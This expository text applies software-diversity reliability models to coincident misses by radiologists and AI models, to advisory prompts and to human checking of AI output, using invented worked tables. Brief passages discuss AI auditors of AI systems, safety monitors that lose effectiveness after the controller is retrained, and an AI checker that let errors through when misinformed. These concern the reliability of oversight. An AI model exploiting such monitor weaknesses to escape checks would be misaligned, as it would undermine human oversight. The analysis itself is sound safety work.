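P(both fail) × P(neither fails) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails)

When two very reliable programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, the covariance of their failures is negative only if they fail together less than about once in a million cases. They would then share fewer than one in 1,000 of their failures, so almost any shared fault would make the covariance positive.

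Finding no joint failures in a test does not prove that a pair fails together less often than it would if its failures were independent. Some of the Knight–Leveson programs failed only about once in 100,000 cases. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together once in ten billion cases. Popov and colleagues point out that a million tests cannot show whether the true rate is above or below that.

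A safety case has to support a claim about the pair in service, such as a high probability that its joint failure rate is below a required limit. A lower average joint rate does not guarantee a higher probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how the rates vary between pairs. Suppose that 95% of the pairs produced by one way of running a project never fail together, and the other 5% have a joint rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives an average of 5 in 100,000. Another way always produces a pair with a joint rate of 8 in 100,000. If the limit is 10 in 100,000, the second way always meets it, while the first misses it one time in 20 despite its lower average. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no study that had found such a reversal but did not rule it out.

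Popov and colleagues identify one multiplication that remains valid for a pair of programs whose quality nobody has measured. If each of two independent projects has a 10% chance of producing a program that fails more often than once in 1,000 cases, the chance that the pair exceeds that rate is at most 1%, because a pair never fails more often than its better program. The argument holds even if some cases are harder than others, because it multiplies the chances of getting a poor program, not the chances of failing on a case. It does require the quality of each program to be independent of the other's. It supports greater confidence in a joint failure rate of one in 1,000, but not a claim of one in a million.

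## What the models predict for a person and a trained model given the same inputs

The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller require only a probability of failure for each channel on each case, so a channel need not be a program. Littlewood and colleagues say the same mathematics describes other problems, including mistakes by different people doing the same task. It also fits a radiologist and a model that read the same mammograms, as long as neither sees the other's answer before deciding. A person who sees the model's output first may follow it, which breaks conditional independence, so everything below assumes separate decisions.

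### Two kinds of population

Let θ_H(x) be the probability that the person who happens to read case x misses it, and θ_M(x) the same probability for the model. People and models come from different populations, so the Littlewood–Miller formula applies, with averages taken over the cases that a channel should flag:

P(both miss) = E[θ_H] × E[θ_M] + Cov(θ_H, θ_M)

Chance enters θ_H in two ways. The rota determines which radiologist reads a mammogram, and the same radiologist may spot a faint tumour one day and miss it another. θ_H is 0.5 if half of all radiologists always miss a certain tumour and the other half never do, and also if every radiologist misses it half the time. The average joint failure rate with a given model is the same in both cases. A second radiologist can help in either case, but a second look by the same radiologist can help only if that radiologist sometimes spots the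 tumour.

For θ_M, the population is the models a developer might have trained. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) apply the Littlewood–Miller model to neural networks in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*. They point out that developers do not make a network's design choices explicitly, because these result from the architecture, training data and optimisation procedure. A training recipe therefore plays the role of a development method. θ_M(x) is the share of models that would miss x among all those the recipe could produce from different random starting values or samples of training data.

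A clinic uses one model, not a population of models. If that model always gives the same output for the same image, its score v_M(x) is 0 or 1 on each case, as for an ordinary program. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) likewise defines a trained model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs on which its response is wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) apply the idea of coincident failure to doctors and language models in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, and note that language models can give inconsistent answers to identical inputs. For such a model, the score on a case is a probability between 0 and 1.

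The joint failure rate of one fixed model and a randomly chosen radiologist is E[θ_H × v_M]. If the model always gives the same output for the same case, this equals the model's miss rate multiplied by the average of θ_H over the cancers it misses. A clinic that knows which cancers its model misses therefore still needs to know how often its radiologists miss those same cancers.

### Which assumptions carry over

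Difficulty is easier to estimate for people than for programs. A hospital can ask twenty radiologists to read the same old mammograms, and the fraction who miss each cancer is a direct estimate of θ_H for that cancer.

Lapses of attention also fit into the model. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. Suppose that a radiologist has a lapse with probability *l*, whatever the case, and misses every cancer during a lapse. Write s(x) for the probability that an attentive radiologist misses x. Then:

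θ_H(x) = *l* + (1 − *l*) × s(x)

Cov(θ_H, θ_M) = (1 − *l*) × Cov(s, θ_M)

Lapses raise the person's miss rate but slightly reduce the covariance. The model still catches cancers at its usual rate during a lapse, so for the misses that lapses cause, multiplying the person's miss rate by the model's gives the correct rate of joint misses. This supports Radpour's argument about fatigue, but the argument weakens if lapses are more common on cases that are also hard for the model, for example if night shifts have both tired staff and poorer images.

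Successive cases are less independent than a reactor's emergencies. A tired radiologist may miss several cancers in one evening, and Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. These effects make failures cluster in time, but clustering alone does not change the joint failure rate on a randomly chosen case, as with programs.

Conditional independence can fail even when the channels have no contact with each other. If a professional body changes its definition of a suspicious finding, radiologists change what they flag, and the developer may relabel the training images to match. A shared influence like this adds Salako and Strigini's third term.

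The populations also change over time, as radiologists gain experience and developers retrain their models, whereas Popov and Littlewood describe the earlier difficulty models as "essentially static". Retraining can substantially change which cases a model gets wrong. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to classify communication sessions as clean or as attacks, then retrained it on twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right, which made up nearly half of its roughly 1,700 errors after retraining.

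Retraining can therefore change which cases the pair misses even when average performance improves. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose neural network compensates for a weakness in its laser sensor but might stop doing so after retraining. They did not test this.

### One record for both channels

A radiologist and a model that read the same mammogram use the same record of the patient, so both lack any information it leaves out.

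If the record lacks the necessary information, the case has high difficulty for both the person and the model. Suppose 2% of cancers leave no trace on a mammogram. A radiologist who flags 5% of normal images and a model that flags 10% of them will flag these cancers at about those rates, because the images look the same as normal ones. Both will miss about 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of these cancers. The joint failure rate across all cancers therefore cannot fall below about 1.7%, however well the two read the other mammograms.

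More often, the record is a noisy picture of the real situation. The same small tumour may be clearly visible in one image and hidden by overlapping tissue in another. Write h for the person's average probability of missing a given tumour over all the images it might have produced, and m for the model's. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov(θ_H, θ_M) = Cov(h, m) + average of Cov(θ_H, θ_M) within each situation

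The first term on the right is positive if the same tumours tend to be hard for both channels. The second is positive if, for a given tumour, the same images tend to be hard for both. Littlewood and colleagues derive the same split for two specific programs, using classes of case instead of situations.

In this invented example, half of all cancers are large tumours that neither channel misses. The rest are small tumours, and half of these happen to get a poor image.

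| | Share of cancers | Person misses | Model misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tumour | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small tumour, clear image | 25% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Small tumour, poor image | 25% | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The person misses 20% of all cancers and the model misses 15%, so if their misses were independent, 3% of cancers would be missed by both. The actual figure is 9%. Of the extra 6 percentage points, 3 come from differences between large and small tumours and 3 from differences between clear and poor images of small ones.

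In this example, the channels are independent for a fixed image but not for a fixed tumour. Anyone who claims conditional independence therefore has to say what is held fixed. The medical version of the claim holds only the disease fixed, so both parts of the covariance remain.

### Separate inputs and private information

Giving each channel its own record removes the covariance that comes from the quality of a shared record, but not the covariance that comes from the difficulty of the case itself. If the model in the example received a separate mammogram, whose quality was independent of the first one's, the joint failure rate would fall from 9% to 6%. This is still twice the product of the two channels' failure rates, because small tumours are harder to detect than large ones in both images.

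Nuclear engineers faced the same question about protection systems in which one program reads temperature and the other reads pressure. *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 1999) examines the argument that such programs fail independently. It assumes, in the argument's favour, that they do so at any given combination of temperature *t* and pressure *p*. The joint failure rate is then the average of θ_T(t) × θ_P(p) over the combinations that occur in use. This average is guaranteed to equal the product of the separate failure rates only if temperature and pressure are unrelated, which they never are in a real reactor. The covariance between θ_T(t) and θ_P(p) could still be zero, but an engineer would need evidence for that.

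Separate sensors protect well against a broken sensor, but they do not guarantee that the people who design the two programs make unrelated mistakes, and Littlewood and colleagues reject any claim of such a guarantee. The corresponding risk for a radiologist and a model with separate images is that both saw few examples of a rare kind of tumour in training.

Information that only one channel has usually lowers the covariance, but how much depends on which cases it helps with. Suppose the radiologist in the example also knows the patient's history. If this halves the radiologist's misses on poor images, from 70% to 35%, the joint failure rate falls from 9% to 4.6%, and the covariance falls from 6 percentage points to 2.9. If it halves the misses on clear images instead, the joint failure rate falls only to 8.9% and the covariance barely changes.

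Private information can also mislead. A reassuring patient history may persuade a radiologist to dismiss a real sign of cancer, which raises their miss rate. The model does not see the history, so it may well catch some of those cancers.

### Three classes of case

The next invented example divides cancers into three classes by how hard they are to detect. Within each class, every cancer is equally hard for a given channel to detect.

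| Class | Share of cancers | Person misses | Model misses | Missed by both, as a share of all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 1% | 0.016% |
| Middle | 15% | 20% | 10% | 0.300% |
| Hard | 5% | 60% | 70% | 2.100% |
| All | 100% | 7.6% | 5.8% | 2.416% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates, 0.076 × 0.058, gives 0.44%. The joint failure rate is 2.42%, over five times as high. The person misses about 42% of the cancers that the model misses (0.0242 / 0.058), compared with 7.6% of all cancers. The hard class contains 5% of the cancers but accounts for 87% of the joint failures.

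The calculation multiplies the two miss rates within each class and adds up the results. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues use the same sum in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004) for two protection channels of a nuclear reactor, with classes defined by the equipment that each emergency requires. The sum is exact only if, within each class, all cases are equally difficult for at least one channel, which is seldom true of real classes. If the harder cancers within a class are harder for both channels, the true joint miss rate is higher than the sum.

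Changing the model while keeping the same person shows which improvements matter to the pair.

| Model | Misses in the easy, middle and hard classes | Miss rate of the model | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1%, 10%, 70% | 5.8% | 2.42% |
| Half as many easy misses | 0.5%, 10%, 70% | 5.4% | 2.41% |
| Half as many hard misses | 1%, 10%, 35% | 4.05% | 1.37% |
| Strong on the hard class | 6%, 6%, 2% | 5.8% | 0.34% |
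| Equally weak on every class | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10.0% | 0.76% |

Halving the model's misses in the easy class leaves the joint rate almost unchanged at 2.41%, while halving its misses in the hard class lowers it to 1.37%. This is partly because the model had more misses to remove in the hard class. Each miss removed there also helps the pair 30 times as much on average. When the model catches one more cancer, the pair benefits only if the person would have missed it, which has a 60% chance in the hard class and a 2% chance in the easy class.

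The model that is strong on the hard class has the same miss rate as the original, 5.8%, but its joint failure rate with the person is only 0.34%. This is below the product of their miss rates, 0.44%, so the covariance is negative. Even the model that misses 10% of every class has a lower joint failure rate with the person than the original does, although it misses far more cancers on its own.

Rosales and colleagues write that methods with different difficulty functions will produce negatively correlated failures. Under the Littlewood–Miller model, such methods can produce negatively correlated failures but don't have to. In the table, the original trained model's failure probability differs from the person's in every class, yet the covariance is still positive because both are most likely to fail on the same class.

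Bishop and colleagues also derive a worst case for an assessor who knows one channel's failure rate in each class but only the average for the other. They assign the second channel's failures to the class where the first channel fails most often until that class is full, then move to the next worst. Suppose a hospital knows its radiologists' miss rates in the three classes but only the model's average of 5.8%. In the worst case, the model misses the entire hard class, which accounts for 5 percentage points of its average, and the remaining 0.8 fall in the middle class. The joint failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.008 × 0.20 = 3.2%. In the best case, all the model's misses are easy cancers and the joint rate is 0.12%. The hospital therefore knows the joint rate only to within a factor of about 27.

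### Learning from human labels

Developers often train a model on labels people gave to similar records. If the labellers overlook a certain kind of cancer, they label images of it as normal, and the model learns to do the same.

The three classes show how strong this effect could be. Suppose one person labels each training image, missing cancers at the rates in the table, and the trained model can tell the classes apart from each other and from normal images. If the model flags a class whenever most of that class's labels say "cancer", it will flag every easy and middle cancer, because labellers catch 98% and 80% of them, and miss every hard cancer, because labellers catch only 40%.

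This model misses 5% of cancers, fewer than the people who labelled its data (7.6%) and the original model (5.8%). Using the majority label removed the labellers' occasional slips but kept the mistakes that most of them make. But the joint failure rate is 0.05 × 0.60 = 3.0%, higher than the original model's 2.4%.

Labels from biopsies and later diagnoses don't copy the labellers' judgement. But doctors mainly biopsy women whose mammograms somebody found suspicious, so a training set built from biopsies alone will lack many of the cancers that people miss. Developers can fill part of the gap by adding earlier mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with cancer.

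Language models depend on people in a similar way, because they learn from text that people wrote. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model trained on medical text may absorb the same rules of thumb that mislead doctors. They also caution against inferring too much because two errors share a name. Doctors and language models both show *anchoring*, or relying too heavily on early information. A doctor may fix on a first impression of the patient, while a language model may be affected by the order of information in its prompt. The two could lead to mistakes on different patients.

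*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) represents common origins with a model from hardware reliability. It concerns AI systems that audit other AI systems. With probability γ, something that the auditor and the audited system share makes both fail. Otherwise, they fail independently, each with probability *q*:

P(both fail) = γ + (1 − γ) × q²

If the reviewers share nothing, γ is zero and the formula reduces to multiplication. The paper acknowledges that this is only an assumption of the model, since reviewers who share nothing still miss the same hard inputs.

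This affects the paper's comparison of a single reviewer of a different origin with a panel of reviewers that share components with the audited system. If each party misses 10% of faults, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate of 1% for the outside reviewer, while no panel can get below γ, so the outside reviewer is better whenever γ exceeds 1%. If some faults are hard for everyone, the outside reviewer's joint rate is above 1%, and the outside reviewer is better only if γ exceeds that higher rate. A person may still be the better reviewer, but by less than multiplying the rates would give.

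### Independence given the true label

Independence given the true answer, the medical sense of conditional independence, is more plausible for some cases than for others. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, which describes a way to train models that complement people, assumes it in a proof only for cases on which people are confident. The paper argues that these cases are easy and that human mistakes on them are rare and resemble random noise. In the three-class example, the assumption fails across all three classes together but holds for easy cancers alone, because each channel has a constant miss rate there. It also holds for lapses that occur regardless of the case.

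However, people are sometimes confident about cases that are not easy. A radiologist may confidently pass a mammogram because the tumour doesn't show on it, and the model is then likely to miss it too. The assumption is safest where an outside check, such as later diagnoses, confirms that people are nearly always right when they are confident.

The proof uses the assumption to calculate how often the person and the model disagree. With miss rates *a* and *b*, they would disagree on a fraction *a* + *b* − 2*ab* of the cancers. For the original three-class pair this gives 12.5%, but the true figure is 8.6%. An analyst who relied on the assumption would overestimate how often the two disagree, and so how often one could correct the other.

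*L2CU* (2026), another method for training a model to complement people, also assumes that the person's and the model's correctness are independent. It uses this assumption to show only that there is a nonzero probability that a combined decision is right when both are wrong. That conclusion is weak enough to hold under some dependence, but the assumption would be risky in an estimate of how often both are wrong.

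### Predictions that a study can test

The Littlewood–Miller formula allows the covariance to be positive or negative, so predicting that people and models will fail together requires a further assumption about what makes cases hard.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, states a condition for software that one AI system writes and another checks. If a single underlying difficulty drives both channels, and neither becomes less likely to fail as that difficulty increases, the covariance between their failure probabilities cannot be negative. The same argument applies to a person and a model. If two cases are drawn independently, whichever is harder for the person is at least as hard for the model. The difference in difficulty for the person and the difference for the model therefore never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. The covariance is half the average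 of that product, so it cannot be negative either.

Tumour size and image quality could act as such an underlying difficulty for a person and a model, while other features may affect only one of them. Ghanem expects the failures of people and machines to overlap less than those of two similar models, because people and machines learn from different data in different ways. As evidence, Ghanem cites images altered slightly to deceive a classifier. These images fool many models, but they influence people only when people have very little time to look, and even then much less than they influence models. Such images are rare in ordinary use, so they are weak evidence about clinical cases, and Ghanem also concludes that the overlap has to be measured for each pair.

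If the main sources of difficulty are common to both channels, studies of people and models that work separately should find the following.

1. Both channels miss more cases than multiplication predicts. A joint rate at or below the product, in a study large enough to tell, would be evidence against a shared source of difficulty in that task, but not against the formula itself.

2. The cases that one channel passes by mistake are harder than average for the other. In the three-class example, the person misses 42% of the cancers that the model missed but only 5.5% of those it flagged. Shi and colleagues make the same kind of comparison when they calculate people's accuracy separately for questions that a model answered rightly and wrongly. A clinic that plans to show radiologists only the mammograms that a model has passed should therefore not expect them to keep their usual miss rate.

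3. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to the performance of the pair. Amoei and colleagues describe two models that are both 90% accurate, one of which fails exactly where doctors fail while the other catches what doctors miss. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* provides a simulated example, in which people classify images of dogs and everyday objects and sometimes take a model's advice. A model trained to agree with people was 61.7% accurate and one trained to help where people are unsure was 61.0% accurate, but the simulated teams were right on 60.7% and 70.0% of the images. A standard model was much more accurate, at 69.9%, but its team reached only 69.1%. Because these teams used advice, the figures illustrate the prediction without testing it for separate decisions. It also follows that an update can improve a model and harm the pair. If a developer replaced the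 model that is strong on the hard class with one that misses 1%, 10% and 50% of the three classes, the model's miss rate would fall from 5.8% to 4.8%, but the joint rate would rise from 0.34% to 1.8%.

4. A different mix of cases changes the joint failure rate, even if neither channel changes. If hard cancers made up 10% of the total instead of 5%, and easy ones 75%, the person's miss rate would rise from 7.6% to 10.5% and the original model's from 5.8% to 9.3%. The joint rate would nearly double, from 2.4% to 4.5%. With the model that is strong on the hard class, it would rise only from 0.34% to 0.39%. A study's joint rate therefore applies to another hospital only if the patients are similar, or if the researchers report results by class so that the hospital can reweight them.

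5. Training a model on cases that people miss can lower the covariance. The method in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* gives more weight in training to images on which people are less confident. This would do little for cancers that radiologists confidently pass, for which developers need later diagnoses. Nor can any weighting help if the record contains no trace of the cancer. A model with limited capacity may also get worse on easy cases in return, as with the one in the table that misses 6% of easy cancers, though the pair can still gain.

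6. Overlap between false alarms reduces their total number. If an alarm from either channel is enough, the number of healthy women flagged is the sum of the two channels' false alarms minus those they have in common. Suppose that a radiologist flags 5% of healthy women and a model flags 8%. If their false alarms were independent, they would together flag 12.6%, or 1,260 out of 10,000 women. If they both flagged the same 3%, the total would be 1,000. Harmless features that look like cancer to both channels should produce this kind of overlap. False alarms have their own difficulty functions, defined on healthy women, so their covariance can differ from that of the misses, and a study has to measure the two separately.

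## When the person sees the model's output before deciding

A radiologist who sees a program's output before deciding may change their mind because of it, for better or worse. If the decision is the radiologist's alone, the pair misses a cancer whenever the radiologist does, even if the program found it. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the reasoning of the software diversity models to this arrangement. They studied a program that highlights suspicious areas of a mammogram with marks called *prompts*. The radiologist looks at the films and prompts, then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The program fails on a cancer if it prompts none of the features that indicate the cancer. Like the miss rates above, the formulas cover only women who have cancer.

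### Two detectors and one judge

The program's designers meant it to make up for lapses of attention. Ideally, the radiologist first examines the films without the prompts, then looks at the prompts and gives any overlooked area the same attention as the rest. Strigini and colleagues split this work into *detection*, noticing the relevant features, and *classification*, judging whether those features are probably cancer. The program and the radiologist both detect features, but only the radiologist classifies them.

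Write D for the probability that both channels overlook the features, and C for the probability that the radiologist misjudges features that at least one of them noticed. Then:

P(miss) = D + (1 − D) × C

D = P(program overlooks) × P(radiologist overlooks) + covariance of difficulty

Suppose the radiologist overlooks 20% of cancers, the program overlooks 10%, and the radiologist misjudges 10% of those that at least one of them notices. Without the program, the radiologist misses 28% of cancers. With it, the miss rate falls to 11.8% if the covariance is zero, but only to 15.4% if the covariance is 0.04. Even with a program that overlooked nothing, the radiologist would still miss 10% of cancers by misjudging them.

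Strigini and colleagues call this the parallel model, and they doubt that it describes real use. Radiologists may not detect and classify in separate steps, so nobody knows how to observe where one ends and the other begins, which makes D and C hard to measure. Radiologists may also overlook and misjudge cancers at different rates once they have the program. They may judge a feature differently if the program prompted it, which would break the conditional independence between the parts of the model. Nothing forces them to examine the films before the prompts. Looking at both together is faster, and they may start doing so without noticing.

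### Conditioning on the program's result

Strigini and colleagues therefore propose a sequential model, which makes no assumption about how the program influences the radiologist. Write Mf for the event that the program (the machine) fails on a cancer, Ms for the event that it succeeds, and Hf for the event that the radiologist's final decision is a miss. Every miss happens either when the program has failed or when it has succeeded. For cancers of class x, which make up a share p(x) of the total, the radiologist's miss rate is therefore an average of two rates, weighted by how often the program fails and succeeds. Adding up the classes gives:

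P(Hf) = sum over all classes x of p(x) × [P(Hf | Ms, x) × P(Ms | x) + P(Hf | Mf, x) × P(Mf | x)]

Any influence of the program, helpful or harmful, appears in the two conditional rates P(Hf | Ms, x) and P(Hf | Mf, x). The variable x could stand for a single case, but nobody could estimate three probabilities for every mammogram, so Strigini and colleagues let it stand for a class of cases that vary little in difficulty, either for the program or for the radiologist.

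When doctors see an AI's output before deciding, their measured error rate is the overall P(Hf) in this formula. Many combinations of the two conditional rates can produce the same P(Hf), including some in which doctors do worse than usual when the AI is wrong. Radpour cites clinical studies in which AI decision support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, and treats this as confirmation that a person and an AI form a parallel system. If the doctors in those studies saw the AI's output, the reduction alone does not confirm this.

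The difference between the two rates is

t(x) = P(Hf | Mf, x) − P(Hf | Ms, x)

If t is 1, the radiologist is right exactly when the program is. If t is 0, the radiologist misses the same share of cancers whether or not the program found them. Since P(Ms | x) is 1 − P(Mf | x), the formula becomes:

P(Hf) = sum over all classes x of p(x) × [P(Hf | Ms, x) + P(Mf | x) × t(x)]

### From a trial to the field

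Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with two classes of cancer. They invented the figures but describe the orders of magnitude as realistic. A trial usually contains a different mix of cases from ordinary practice, and the trial in their example has twice the share of difficult cancers.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| **Share in the trial** | 80% | 20% |
| **Share in the field** | 90% | 10% |
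| **Program fails** | 7% | 41% |
| **Radiologist misses when the program fails** | 18% | 90% |
| **Radiologist misses when the program succeeds** | 14% | 40% |
| **t** | 0.04 | 0.50 |

With this program, radiologists miss 14.3% of easy cancers (0.93 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.18) and 60.5% of difficult ones (0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.90). Weighting these by the shares of the two classes gives an overall miss rate of 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in the field.

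Suppose the developers can make the program fail one tenth as often on either the easy or the difficult cancers. The table shows the effect of each change, and of a program that never fails.

| Program | Program's failure rate in the field | Radiologist's miss rate in the trial | Radiologist's miss rate in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 4.7% | 23.3% | 18.7% |
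| Improved on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Perfect | 0% | 19.2% | 16.6% |

Improving the program on easy cancers lowers its own failure rate more, by over half, but barely changes the radiologist's miss rate in the field. The reduction in the radiologist's miss rate from an improvement in one class is the share of cancers in that class, times the reduction in the program's failure rate there, times t. That is 0.9 × 0.063 × 0.04 = 0.2 percentage points for easy cancers and 0.1 × 0.369 × 0.50 = 1.8 points for difficult ones. Radiologists catch most easy cancers whether or not the program prompts them, so extra prompts for them change few decisions.

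The last row shows the lowest miss rates that improving the program alone can achieve. Even with a perfect program, radiologists still miss 14% of easy cancers and 40% of difficult ones, or 16.6% of all cancers in the field. Reducing these rates further requires a change in how radiologists respond to correct prompts.

The same result can be written with a covariance:

P(Hf) = E[P(Hf | Ms, x)] + P(Mf) × E[t] + Cov(P(Mf | x), t)

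For the original program in the field, the three terms are 16.6%, 0.9% and 1.4%, which add up to 18.9%. The third term, the covariance, is positive because the program fails most often on the difficult cancers, where its failures have the most effect on the radiologist's decisions. An analyst who used only the averages would leave out the covariance and predict 17.5%.

### Influence or hidden difficulty

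A high t suggests that radiologists rely on the program, but Strigini and colleagues warn that it may instead come from differences in difficulty among the cases in a class. If the radiologist and the program both tend to succeed on the easier cases and fail on the harder ones, the radiologist will do worse when the program fails, even if the program has no influence on the radiologist.

The small tumours in the earlier example show how large this effect can be. Half have a clear image and half a poor one. The person misses 10% of those with a clear image and 70% of those with a poor one, and the model misses 10% and 50%. Suppose that the person ignores the model, and that an analyst puts all small tumours in one class. The model misses 30% of the class and both miss 18%, so the person misses 60% of the tumours that the model missed (0.18 / 0.30), but only 31% of those that it found. The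 analyst would calculate a t of 0.29, although the true value is zero for each kind of image. The analyst would then use the formula to predict that halving the model's failure rate on both kinds of image reduces the person's miss rate from 40% to about 36%, when it would actually stay at 40%.

Strigini and colleagues therefore prefer to call t a "coherence index", a measure of how closely the radiologist's results follow the program's. Dividing the cases more finely helps only if the analyst can identify what makes them difficult.

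We can better separate the program's influence from the difficulty of the cases by measuring how people do on the same cases without the program. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms with and without prompts, in random order. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without prompts, then estimated how prompts changed the chance of a correct decision at each level of difficulty. They found that prompts helped some readers and hindered others.

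This design shows how a particular program's output affects decisions on each case. But if the program always produces the same output for a case, readers see only a success or only a failure on it, so the design cannot give t for that case. To measure t directly, an experimenter would have to randomly assign readers to see the same mammogram with either a correct or an incorrect output.

Another option is to record the person's answer before and after they see the output. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives counts from seven clinical studies of this kind. In one, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. Before seeing its output, they were wrong on 47.9% of the readings where the tool was wrong and 14.0% of those where it was right, a gap of 34 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was 53 points. Nearly two thirds of the final gap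 was therefore present before the endoscopists saw the output, which the final decisions alone would not have shown. The increase is better evidence of the tool's influence than the whole gap, although a second look at the clip may also have changed some answers. A comparison group that looked twice without the tool would show how many answers change for that reason.

### When seeing the output helps

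Even a correctly measured t doesn't show whether radiologists do better with the program than without it, because neither of the two conditional rates is the unaided miss rate. Strigini and colleagues point out that radiologists who distrust the program and disregard its output would have a t of zero, but the prompts might still distract them.

Suppose that a radiologist working alone misses 30% of a class of equally difficult cancers. With a program that marks suspicious areas, the radiologist misses 15% of the cancers it marks but 60% of those it fails to mark, because the lack of a prompt is falsely reassuring. The overall miss rate is then 15% plus 0.45 times the program's failure rate, so the program helps only if it fails on fewer than a third of these cancers. If it fails on 20%, the radiologist misses 24%. If the two decided separately and an alarm from either were enough, they would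 together miss only 6% (0.20 × 0.30), but the clinic would have to act on every prompt, including those on harmless features.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* assumes that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision. Under this assumption, it shows that the final decision is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone if and only if the person is usually right when they keep their own answer against the AI's, and the AI is usually right when the person switches to its answer.

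The AI passed its half of this test in all seven studies, but people failed theirs in four. In a study of knee scans, clinicians kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases. Their final decisions were right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI. The clinicians deferred to the AI too little. They kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. The paper describes such results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but that explanation doesn't fit the knee data well.

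People can also use advice badly because they misjudge how much of it is new. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information although both draw partly on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a suspicious area is cancer. The image favours a harmless explanation by 3 to 1, but the patient's history favours cancer by 5 to 1, so the combined odds are 5 to 3 in favour of cancer. A program that has analysed the same image reports odds of 3 to 1 that the area is harmless. If the radiologist counts this as fresh evidence, the odds become 9 to 5 against cancer, and they may dismiss a case they would otherwise have recalled.

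In this model, the benefit of advice is the value of the new information it contains minus the loss from using it badly. When the person and the AI share little information, advice helps even a person who counts the shared part twice. When they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. When they share a lot, the best arrangement is for either the person or the AI to decide alone. Amin and colleagues assume that people don't learn to discount the parts of the advice they already know, so training could change these results.

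### Why t may change when the program improves

The predictions above for improved programs keep t fixed in each class. Strigini and colleagues expect these predictions to be a good guide only for small changes.

The overall t, calculated across all classes, can change even if nobody behaves differently. In the field example, radiologists miss 46% of the cancers on which the original program fails. After the program improves on easy cancers, they miss 80% of the cancers on which it still fails. They respond to each class as before, but most of the program's remaining failures are on difficult cancers. The same improvement raises the overall t from 0.31 to 0.65.

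*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) describes the same effect for a program whose output a second program checks. The share of failures that the checker detects depends on which failures the first program produces. Fixing a bug can make the pair less reliable if the checker always caught that bug's failures and the fix introduces a new bug whose failures the checker cannot catch. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a similar effect in simulated autonomous vehicles, each with a separate safety monitor that could trigger emergency action. Training the controller further sometimes made the monitor less effective, and could make the vehicle less safe even though the controller itself behaved more safely.

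When the checker is a person, t can also change within a class, because people adapt. Radiologists who believe the program has improved may become less attentive. Strigini and colleagues think this effect may be limited in screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. A program that fails on 10.4% of cancers misses a cancer in fewer than about one woman in 1,000, which is too rare for most radiologists to notice if the rate changed.

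Where people do know the error rate, checking less can be a sensible response. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI-written drafts. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, the chance that the worker still hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/5), so finding it takes five minutes on average. Repairing an error takes 10 minutes, while missing one takes up 600 minutes later. Another minute of checking finds an error with probability *q* × e^(−V/5) / 5, and finding one saves 590 minutes. Further checking is worth the time until *q* × e^(−V/5), the chance that the draft contains an error the worker hasn't found, falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%.

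A worker who follows this rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts whenever the AI's error rate, *q*, is above 0.85%. The share of the AI's errors that escape is therefore 0.85% divided by *q*, which is 8.5% when *q* is 10% and 42% when *q* is 2%. A draft without errors cannot lead to an escape, so this share is also t. Improving the AI saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until *q* falls below 0.85% and the worker stops checking altogether.

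The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how checking works. If the worker stops at the first error found, slightly more errors go uncaught as the AI improves, rising from 0.60% at a *q* of 30% to 0.84% at a *q* of 2%. Lijo also tested the model with an AI as the checker. It checked more when told that the error rate was higher, but it switched abruptly between checking and not checking rather than adjusting gradually. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when told the true rate. This experiment is not direct evidence about people.

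Other pressures reduce checking too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

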